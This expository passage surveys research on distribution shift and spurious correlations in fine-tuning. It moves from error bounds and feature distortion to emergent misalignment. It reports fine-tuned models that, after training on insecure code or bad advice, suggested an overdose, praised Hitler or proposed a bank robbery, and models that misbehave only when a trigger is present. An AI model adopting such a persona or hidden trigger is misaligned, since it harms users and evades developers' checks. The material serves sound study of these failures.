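The rule "Spanish means code" is wrong on 10% of the training passages. With the weights, its error becomes 5 × 5% + 5 × 5% = 50%, the rate the developer would see in use. These weights assume that the passages within each cell stay the same. For example, the Spanish prose she receives later must resemble the Spanish prose she collected.

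The weights also make the estimate noisier. A common measure of the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw², which here is about 360 for 1,000 passages. If the correlation reversed completely, so that the two common cells fell to 5% each and the other two rose to 45% each, the weights would be 0.11 and 9, and the effective number would drop to about 123.

As the rare cells shrink, their weights grow without limit. At a training share of 0.05% each, the weight is 500, and on average only one of the 1,000 passages comes from either rare cell. That passage must represent half of the inputs in use. At a share of zero, the weight would be 25% divided by zero, which is undefined, and a model's answers on Spanish prose have no effect on its training loss. Its behaviour there depends on what it learned in pretraining and on the biases of gradient descent, such as the bias towards features that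 are easy to extract.

### What the error bound leaves unknown

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on a new distribution. They do not assume that the labelling rule stays the same. For every classifier h in a class H, with high probability,

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ + sampling error.

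Here ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) are the error rates of h on the two distributions. The divergence d(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between P and Q in how often two classifiers from H disagree. The term λ is the lowest total error, ε_P + ε_Q, that any single classifier in H can achieve. The sampling error comes from estimating the divergence from a limited number of examples.

The four rules from the start of the subject make a small class on which to try this. "Code" and "Spanish" disagree on 10% of the training passages and on 50% of those in use. No other pair of rules shows a larger difference, so half the divergence is 40%. The rule "code" is always right, which makes λ zero. Ignoring the sampling error, the bound gives:

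| The model answers "code" when the passage is | Error in training | Bound on error in use | Actual error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| code | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Spanish | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| both code and Spanish | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| code, Spanish or both | 5% | 45% | 25% |

The bound is exact for the worst rule and much too high for the best. If the rare cells are empty in training, half the divergence rises to 50% and all four rules have zero training error. The bound is then 50% for every rule, so it can't be used to choose between them. The bound would also stay the same if the developer wanted a language detector instead, because λ would still be zero.

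A developer can estimate the divergence using only unlabelled examples, by training a classifier to tell new inputs from the training inputs. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence. Finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues use an approximation.

A developer cannot estimate λ from unlabelled data, however much is available. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and adapted for a new user. Suppose newsletters are 20% of everyone's mail, and only the new user considers them spam. The two sets of mail look identical, so the divergence is zero. But any filter must misclassify newsletters for either the existing users or the new one, so λ is 20%, and a filter that is perfect for the existing users will be wrong on 20% of the new user's mail. Tian (2024) presents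 a related bound with separate terms for a change in the labelling rule, called posterior drift, and a change in the inputs. The developer still needs labels from the new distribution to estimate posterior drift.

For large models, the sampling error makes the guarantee empty. It is

4√[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m]

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, δ the allowed probability of failure, and D the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With D = 1,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the term is already 0.68, so the bound is worse than guessing. The bound is more useful as a list of what could go wrong than as a forecast for a fine-tuned language model.

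### Damage from fine-tuning itself

Performance can also fall when the distribution shifts even without any spurious feature, because fine-tuning changes the model's internal features more for some inputs than for others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this effect and calls it feature distortion.

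A model with three parameters can show what happens when the distribution changes. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ = b₂ = 1 from pretraining and v is a new output weight that starts at zero. Every fine-tuning example has x₂ = 0.

If the developer trains only v, it rises to 2 and the model is right on every input. If she trains all three numbers, the gradient for b₂ is always zero because x₂ never varies, but v and b₁ both grow. With very small steps, training stops at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60, whose product is 2. The model then fits every training example, but it returns 1.25 instead of 2 on an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Stopping early would not have helped, because v was smaller earlier in training.

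Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with squared error. They then compared three methods on image models, with six training datasets and ten test sets from shifted distributions:

| What was trained | Average accuracy, same distribution | Average accuracy, shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **All the weights** | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| **Only the last layer** | 82.9% | 66.2% |
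| **The last layer first, then all the weights** | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The small example shows why the third method does well. If v is already 2 when full training starts, the loss is zero and nothing else has to change. In one of the datasets, features changed more for familiar inputs than for shifted ones, as the theory predicts, but the difference was modest (an average distance of 0.0188 against 0.0167). Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone.

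Last-layer training did better than full fine-tuning when the shift was large and the pretrained features were good. When the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, clip art and paintings, full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and last-layer training 79.7%. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to closely resemble the training data, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and last-layer training 82.7%. Full fine-tuning could also do better under shift when the pretrained features were poorer and needed more adjustment.

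These experiments are from 2022 and used image classifiers with a new output layer. BERT fine-tuned for inference also has a new classifier on top, so the argument applies to it fairly directly. A language model fine-tuned to write its answers keeps its pretrained output layer, so this distortion should be weaker there, although the theorem does not show by how much.

### Features that survive in the network

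*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks that rely on a shortcut often still represent the target feature well, but their last layer gives it too little weight.

Their main evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the standard version, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on several versions and recorded its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it handles worst. They then tested it again with a plain grey background behind every bird:

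| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Bird and background unrelated** | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| **95% matching** | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| **100% matching** | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| **Grey backgrounds only** | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training data for the network in the third row included no images of water birds on land. The network did badly on such images, but with the background removed, it recognised the birds about as well as a network trained on balanced data, so the shortcut had not displaced the target feature.

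The last row makes the 73.8% harder to interpret. That network saw only grey backgrounds in training, so it could not have learned to associate water with water birds, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds apparently did about as much harm as misleading ones. A low worst-group score therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on Shah and colleagues' paired images, which have an easy picture in one half and a harder one in the other. When the easy half always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier on their final features could still recover the harder half in two of the three datasets. It did less well in the third, where the harder half was a photograph of a car or truck, until the training data included a few mismatched pairs. Whether the harder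 half remains recoverable thus depends on how much harder it is and on whether the training data contains any counterexamples.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the last layer on medical data. This could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

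Fine-tuning can both distort and preserve features, because the two outcomes concern different distribution shifts. Waterbirds recombines kinds of birds and backgrounds that the network has already seen, so training has kept the relevant features in use. Kumar and colleagues tested inputs that differ from the training data in directions along which training never adjusted the features.

### Supervised and preference training compared

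Most of this work is on classifiers. For language models that write answers, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and a second preference method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a judgement of each answer as good or bad instead of pairs. The researchers planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, fine-tuned three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on wider distributions. The table gives average accuracy, first at 10% and then at 90%:

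| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths:** good solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| **Maths:** answers are always 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| **Documents:** good answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| **Documents:** good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
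| **Documents:** answers never come from the start of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| **Documents:** the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| **Instructions:** answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On mathematics, DPO and KTO were more accurate than supervised fine-tuning at both levels. On questions about documents, supervised fine-tuning was usually more accurate, but it also had the largest drops. When the response in nearly all the training examples was a refusal to answer, its accuracy dropped by 36 points, to below DPO's. DPO was the steadiest method overall and never lost more than about three points on these tasks. Two further instruction-following tasks are uninformative because almost every model scored close to zero.

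The planted patterns that did the most harm left something out of the training data. Patterns that added an unnecessary date or word did little harm, but this may be partly due to how the models were tested. A language model judged the answers about documents for correctness, and an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct, so accuracy alone does not show how often the models had learned to add one.

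The methods also differed in how much training they involved, which confounds the comparison. Supervised training made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. DPO and KTO each made one pass, at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ respectively. The preference-trained models may have changed less simply because they received less training, which would explain both their stability and their lower scores on documents. A fair test would compare models that had moved equally far from their starting point.

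### Correlations without exceptions

In those experiments, at least a tenth of the data lacked the pattern or contained it. Two other studies from 2025 trained language models on correlations with no exceptions, so their answers on new combinations depended on the models' own biases.

The first kind of correlation is between sentence structure and subject matter. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?". The model still answers "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

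To study this under control, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own grammatical pattern. They then tested the same pairs with their usual pattern and with a pattern from another subject area:

| Model | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Usual pattern, random words |
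|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-2 1B** | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| **OLMo-2 7B** | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| **OLMo-2 13B** | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

Reversing the meaning of the key words had almost no effect, while changing the grammatical pattern roughly halved accuracy. Larger models were no more robust, although they were more accurate on paraphrases within the usual subject area, from 53% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest. The pattern alone was not enough, since scores were low for random words.

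The design may exaggerate the problem, because the statements were deliberately neutral and said only that one thing was associated with another. The grammatical pattern was therefore also the best clue to which association the model should complete, so some of the errors may have occurred because the question was ambiguous.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. In one task, judging the sentiment of tweets, they replaced words with synonyms. OLMo-2 7B scored 85% with templates they classed as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

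This evidence is weaker, partly because a template counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so any sensitivity to wording would produce a gap, whatever its cause. Several of the scores are multiples of a sixth, an eighth or a ninth, which suggests very small samples. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this data. They did not test reasoning models.

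More training data might be expected to help, but it cannot break a tie if every new example follows the same pattern. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, varied the amount of data in a benchmark called the Spurious Token Game. A model reads eight numbers about a person and predicts whether the risk of cancer is high or low. The risk is high when

1.2 × smoking + 0.7 × weight − exercise ≥ 7.2.

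In the training data, three other numbers depend on these causes. "Yellow fingers" is 1.5 times smoking, clothing size equals weight, and "hormones" is half of exercise, all rounded down. Two more numbers are irrelevant. In the shifted test, all eight numbers are independent.

For example, someone with 8 for smoking, 4 for weight and 2 for exercise has a score of 10.4, so their risk is high. In training, this person would have 12 for yellow fingers, 4 for clothing size and 1 for hormones. In the shifted test, those last three numbers might be 3, 9 and 7. A model that worked backwards from them would calculate −5.3 and answer "low".

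The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test and then on the shifted one, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model and method | 400 examples | 800 examples | 1,600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TinyLlama 1.1B, all weights** | 62.3 / 53.5 | 89.5 / 60.8 | 95.5 / 65.3 |
| **TinyLlama 1.1B, LoRA** | 62.8 / 59.3 | 83.5 / 56.8 | 96.0 / 61.5 |
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B, all weights** | 55.0 / 53.5 | 94.5 / 79.0 | 95.5 / 79.8 |
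| **Qwen2.5 1.5B, LoRA** | 81.5 / 78.5 | 93.3 / 82.0 | 95.8 / 82.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA** | 90.5 / 86.3 | 93.3 / 64.5 | 96.0 / 88.3 |

With 1,600 examples, all five had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but their shifted accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 88.3%. LoRA had no consistent advantage over training all the weights. It did better for Qwen at every size, but for TinyLlama it did better only with 400 examples.

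Llama's score fell from 86.3% to 64.5% when the training data doubled from 400 to 800 examples, then recovered to 88.3% when the data doubled again. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to instability caused by spurious correlations. With 400 test questions, the drop is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of questions. But they used one random seed throughout, so the results do not establish that training on 800 examples is worse than training on 400. Repeated training on the same data can produce models that behave very differently under distribution shift, as the 100 versions of BERT did on HANS.

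Why shifted accuracy could reach 88% is less obvious. Yellow fingers predict smoking exactly, and clothing size predicts weight exactly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the causes. Rounding makes hormones a slightly poorer predictor than exercise, which is a small hint. The names may be a larger hint, since a model's pretraining data include statements that smoking causes cancer but probably not that large clothes do. That would fit the largest model's higher scores, but Han and colleagues did not test it by replacing the names with meaningless labels.

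Causal attention tuning penalises the model during training when words marked as causes receive too little attention relative to other words. For Llama with 800 examples, this raised accuracy on data from the changed distribution from 64.5% to 90.5%.

### When a weaker model supplies the labels

The distribution can also shift between two stages of training. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker teacher model learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a larger one. A stronger pretrained student model learns from those labels and often becomes more accurate than its teacher. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked whether the student still outperforms its teacher when a minority of examples break a correlation.

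Let η_ℓ be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, η_u its share of the data that the teacher labels, and η_t its share of the test data. In the simplest case of their theory, the two models represent the difference between the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

teacher: p + k(η_t − η_ℓ)²
student: 1 + k(η_u − η_ℓ)²

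where p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation, and k measures how far apart the groups are in it. With p = 2 and k = 20, the formulas give:

| Minority share, labelled data | Minority share, data the teacher labels | Minority share, test | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
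| 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.20 | 2.80 |

Balancing the second dataset removes most of the student's advantage if the teacher's data were unbalanced. The teacher's labels are most reliable for the mixture of groups it learned from. The student averages the teacher's errors over its own data, and those errors cancel out only if both datasets have the same mixture. In the last row, the mismatch is large enough to make the student worse than its teacher.

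Experiments on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When the teachers had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students gained most from equally unbalanced data and gained less as the minority's share rose towards half. When the teachers had learned from balanced data, a larger minority share helped. Liu and colleagues kept the pretrained networks frozen and trained only the final layer, so the results do not show how a language model would behave if training changed all its weights.

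They also retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the teacher less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With an unbalanced teacher and balanced data, accuracy improved partly because the confident examples included fewer from the minority, which brought the student's mixture closer to the teacher's.

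## When the correlated feature is a persona or attitude

In the examples so far, the spurious feature was usually a property of the input, such as its language. It can also be a property of the answers, such as the attitude of their apparent author. If every answer in a fine-tuning sample reads like the work of a malicious or old-fashioned writer, a model can fit the sample by adopting that character, which may then show in its answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call such a character a persona, a pattern of behaviour that stays much the same across tasks.

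### Insecure code and the teaching control

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by chance and published it in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities and did not warn the user. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that, when asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned models suggested that a bored user take a large quantity of sleeping pills and often named Hitler or Stalin as inspiring historical figures. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time after the fine-tuning and never before it.

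The effect varies between models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large, newer Qwen models on eight open-ended questions, each asked 30 times. The amount of data also matters. Betley and colleagues found little misalignment with only 500 different examples.

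Two control groups of fine-tuned models showed no misalignment. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users' messages asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A model can therefore learn to write vulnerable code without becoming broadly harmful if the code is what the user asked for.

Other kinds of data have the same effect as insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the insecure-code result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using 44 questions and a stricter grader. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets produced more misalignment than the code did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery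 and a Ponzi scheme.

### Bird names and German cities

Harmless data can also give a model a persona. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, reports that Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to use archaic bird names can make it adopt a 19th-century persona, which changes its answers to questions unrelated to birds. A writer who uses those names probably lived when they were current, so the training data fit both "use old bird names" and "write as someone from the 19th century would".

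*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar case. A model learned to answer numbers with place names, such as "Danzig" for 91. The training data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the history of the imperial and Nazi eras unprompted. Danzig is the German name of what is now the Polish city of Gdańsk, and a present-day writer would be less likely to use it.

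### Curation as a common cause

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain such results as confounding. In their causal graph, the curator's intent C determines both the task T, such as writing vulnerable code, and the persona S that all the answers share:

T ← C → S

Every example in the sample is vulnerable code from an apparently malicious author, so the sample cannot show which of the two features the model should learn. It fills only one cell of the four-cell grid, whereas the sample for Spanish and code filled two.

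They then write the fine-tuned model's answer to any prompt x as an average over the personas p that it might adopt:

P_θ(y | x) = Σ_p P_θ(y | x, p) · P_θ(p | x)

Here y is an answer and θ is the model's weights after fine-tuning. The first factor is the probability that persona p would give this answer, and the second is the probability of persona p for this prompt. In a pretrained model, the persona depends on the context, so a question about software security makes an engineer persona more likely, and a child's question makes a teacher persona more likely. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on the insecure code shifts probability towards the malicious persona for every prompt, including prompts unlike anything in the sample.

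Suppose a malicious persona would give a bored user harmful advice 80% of the time and the ordinary assistant never would. If the malicious persona has a probability of 0.1%, the model gives harmful advice in 0.08% of its answers to bored users. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 25%, the rate becomes 20%, even though neither persona's behavior toward bored users has changed.

The sum does not explain why the probability should rise for a bored user as well as for a programmer. It holds for any set of probabilities, including one in which the malicious persona appears only in coding. A further assumption is needed, for instance that each persona has a score b_p that applies to all prompts, with P(p | x) proportional to exp(b_p + c_p(x)), where c_p(x) depends on the prompt. Training on an answer y then changes the shared score in proportion to

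∂ log P(y | x) / ∂b_p = P(p | x, y) − P(p | x).

A persona's score therefore rises if seeing the answer makes that persona more likely. Suppose the malicious persona hides a vulnerability in 80% of its programs and the ordinary assistant introduces one by mistake in 1%. An insecure answer raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0.1% to about 7.4%, so training raises its score. But if the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, both personas may write it 80% of the time. The answer is then no evidence of malice, and the score does not change. Inoculation prompting, a method that adds requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, relies on a similar effect.

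Because the score is shared, the odds of the malicious persona grow by the same factor on every prompt. If its probability rises from 0.1% to 25% on one prompt, its odds grow 333-fold. On a child's question where its probability started at one in 100,000, the same factor would raise it to only about 0.3%. The model could behave very differently across questions even if a single score accounted for the whole change.

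A model need not express the persona equally in every context, however. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and these models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a less deliberate case, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. The model looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the mixture, but with a system prompt about coding, it gave more misaligned answers as the share of insecure code grew. The harmless conversations supplied some examples of other contexts without the persona, and the model learned to express the persona mainly in a coding context.

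The teaching control supports this account, though not quite in the way Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe. They say it changed the instructions for generating the data from a malicious framing to an educational one, but Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, said that only the users' requests changed and the assistant's answers stayed identical. Any trace of malice in the code was therefore in both versions and was not enough to produce misalignment, so "curation" has to include the pairing of answers with requests.

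An ordinary dataset can have the same problem. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit that leaned politically right, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. A developer who only wanted better financial advice might not think to test for this.

### Spurious relative to which distribution

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the persona spurious because the task and the persona are independent in pretraining data. Most code is not written by people who are hiding something. They split the loss on each example into −log p(T) for the task and −log p(S | T) for the persona given the task. If the pretrained model gives the malicious persona a probability of 0.1%, the persona term starts at 6.9 nats. They argue that most of the gradient comes from the persona because it is the unexpected pattern.

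But strict independence would undermine their own explanation of the teaching control. If vulnerable code were no more common among malicious programmers than among others, it would be no evidence of malice, whatever the user had asked for. In real text, programmers who hide vulnerabilities without a warning are presumably more likely to be malicious than other programmers. In the numerical example, the code makes the malicious persona 74 times as likely, but its probability is still only 7.4%. A sample in which every answer seems to come from that persona can therefore be very unlikely under the pretrained model, even though the link between persona and code is real, like the link between archaic bird names and the 19th century.

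The persona is therefore informative relative to the pretraining distribution. Whether it is also informative relative to the fine-tuning distribution depends on the developer's purpose, as it did for Spanish and code. If she needs vulnerable programs to test a security scanner and will never ask for anything else, a malicious persona always gives the right answer, but if the model will also talk to bored users, the persona fails on most of the wider distribution. Someone who wanted a model to write period fiction might want the 19th-century persona and consider the bird names incidental.

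The interventional definition depends less on her plans. If a teacher rather than a malicious author had written the vulnerable program, it would still be a correct answer to a request for vulnerable code, so the persona does not cause correctness on the coding task. But to apply this test, she still has to specify which answers are correct.

### Persona or lost safety training

The fine-tuned model might instead have lost some of its safety training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* compares a developer's controls to a superego on top of a text predictor. It proposes that fine-tuning "broke the superego", so the model returned to its default behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* also describes the effect as erosion of safety alignment.

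Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of a few specific problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. If losing safety training fully explained broad misalignment, the model without it should have been broadly misaligned from the start. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models refused harmful requests much more often than jailbroken models did. Safety training also does not teach a model which century it is in, so losing it would not explain the bird-name result.

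Erosion probably still contributes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones also caused some, and it's hard to see what malicious persona those would suggest. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry et al., 2026) trained models to show particular traits and found changes that did not depend on the trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, these changes moved the model towards its original pretrained version.

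The best evidence for a persona inside the model comes from Wang and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong advice, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named one of the ten the "toxic persona" feature, based on the texts that activated it. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed misalignment. The autoencoder learned its components from pretraining data, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something the model already represented.

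Other traits spread in a similar way. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned in one subject area to be evil, sycophantic or prone to fabrication showed the same trait in other areas. The evil trait was much weaker than the other two, possibly because safety training still had some effect.

### Whether the general solution is easier

Confounding explains why the sample permits both a narrow solution (give bad medical advice) and a general one (be harmful), but not why training so often finds the general one. "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard" (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper compared the two solutions on measures of efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach. An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change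 to the weights, and a stable one keeps fitting the data when the weights are disturbed.

A model with two weights shows how efficiency could favour the general solution. One weight, g, affects every topic, and the other, n, affects only medicine. The model's tendency to give harmful advice is g + 0.5n on medical questions and g on all others. Both weights start at zero. The training data are all medical, and fitting them requires a tendency of 1.

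| | g | n | Length of the weight change | Tendency on medical questions | Tendency on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow solution** | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| **Solution that gradient descent finds** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but the narrow one requires a change more than twice as large. Gradient descent changes g twice as fast as n, so most of the learning affects every topic. If the coefficient of n were 2 instead of 0.5, the tendency on other questions would be only 0.2. As with the simpler shortcuts, the result depends on how strongly the pretrained model represents each feature.

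This view is compatible with the persona account, since a persona may make the general solution easy. Wang and colleagues found support for this when they trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them, yet it became misaligned in many subject areas. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to characters such as a "bad boy" persona.

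Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Runs that fitted the training data better were generally more misaligned elsewhere. On 320 questions about harm, no run with lower training loss than another scored more than about two points out of 100 higher on alignment. This is a fairly weak test because none of the schedules rewarded the model for staying narrow, but it suggests that a developer is unlikely to find the narrow solution by accident.

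Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the link between narrow and general learning in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports under many different settings. The rates of unsafe answers in the trained and untrained areas approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_untrained) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

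The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to 50% of home-repair questions. If weaker training lowered the medical rate to 50%, the home-repair rate would fall to 31%.

For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, different LoRA and weight-decay settings changed the slope β by at most 0.13. These settings could reduce misalignment elsewhere mainly by making the model learn less of the bad medical advice. But changing which layers were trained did alter the slope. For transfer from medicine to home repairs, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. So a model can learn the bad advice with less spread to other domains, though ordinary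 full-model training did not produce this result. The line predicted unsafe answers less well in a model left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.67, compared with at least 0.9 for every fit that included all the models.

### Tangent-space overlap

The two-weight model is a special case of a result by Awasthi and colleagues, who prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning must change outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning examples. For an input x, let J_x be the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. The gradients J_x at the fine-tuning examples span a subspace of weight space called the fine-tuning tangent space. Gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights only along directions in this space, because every step is a linear combination of those gradients.

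Next, take a distribution of other inputs, on which the developer doesn't want the model to change, and define K as the average of J_xᵀJ_x over these inputs. If the weights change by v, then vᵀKv is the average squared change in the outputs on these inputs. The tangent-space overlap γ is the smallest effect that any direction v in the fine-tuning tangent space can have, relative to its length:

γ² = min vᵀKv / ‖v‖².

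If γ is above zero, moving the weights in any direction available to fine-tuning also changes the outputs on the other inputs. For a linear model, this gives a lower bound. Let Δ be the total weight change, r₀ the vector of errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, and J_S the matrix of gradients at those examples.

1. The spillover, defined as half the average squared change on the other inputs, is ½ΔᵀKΔ. Since Δ lies in the tangent space, this is at least ½γ²‖Δ‖².
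2. To fit the examples, the weight change must remove the initial error, so the length of J_SΔ equals ‖r₀‖. If σ is the largest factor by which J_S can stretch a vector, then ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r₀‖/σ.
3. Together, these give

spillover ≥ ½(γ‖r₀‖/σ)².

In the two-weight model, the medical gradient is (1, 0.5) and the gradient for other questions is (1, 0). This gives γ² = 0.8, σ² = 1.25 and an initial error of 1, so the bound is 0.32. The actual spillover is half the square of 0.8, which is also 0.32.

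For non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with an unspecified constant instead of ½. A low learning rate does not avoid the spillover, because the weights still have to change enough to fit the examples. A penalty on the size of the weight change may reduce the spillover only by making the model fit the examples less well.

The bound also fits the result of the teaching control. A model that already writes insecure code on request has a small initial error, so the guaranteed spillover is small. However, the theorem concerns only the size of the change. The persona account tries to explain why outputs become malicious after training on insecure code, or Victorian after training on bird names.

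The theorem's conditions are narrow. It assumes squared error, but language models usually train on cross-entropy. It also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting point, which Rahimi Afzal and colleagues could guarantee only with an explicit penalty. Finally, the number of examples times the number of outputs per example must be much smaller than the number of weights. The insecure-code data are far from meeting this condition. If each of the 6,000 answers has 100 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are 60 billion outputs, more than the number of weights in a 32-billion-parameter model.

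Even within that range, the bound weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the direction in the tangent space that least affects the other outputs. If a single direction leaves them unchanged, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Awasthi and colleagues tested the result on linear and simple non-linear models, where overlap predicted the spillover and distance between inputs did not. The theorem shows how a small edit can have wide effects, but it does not yet predict how far misalignment will spread in a large language model.

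### Which questions bring out the misalignment

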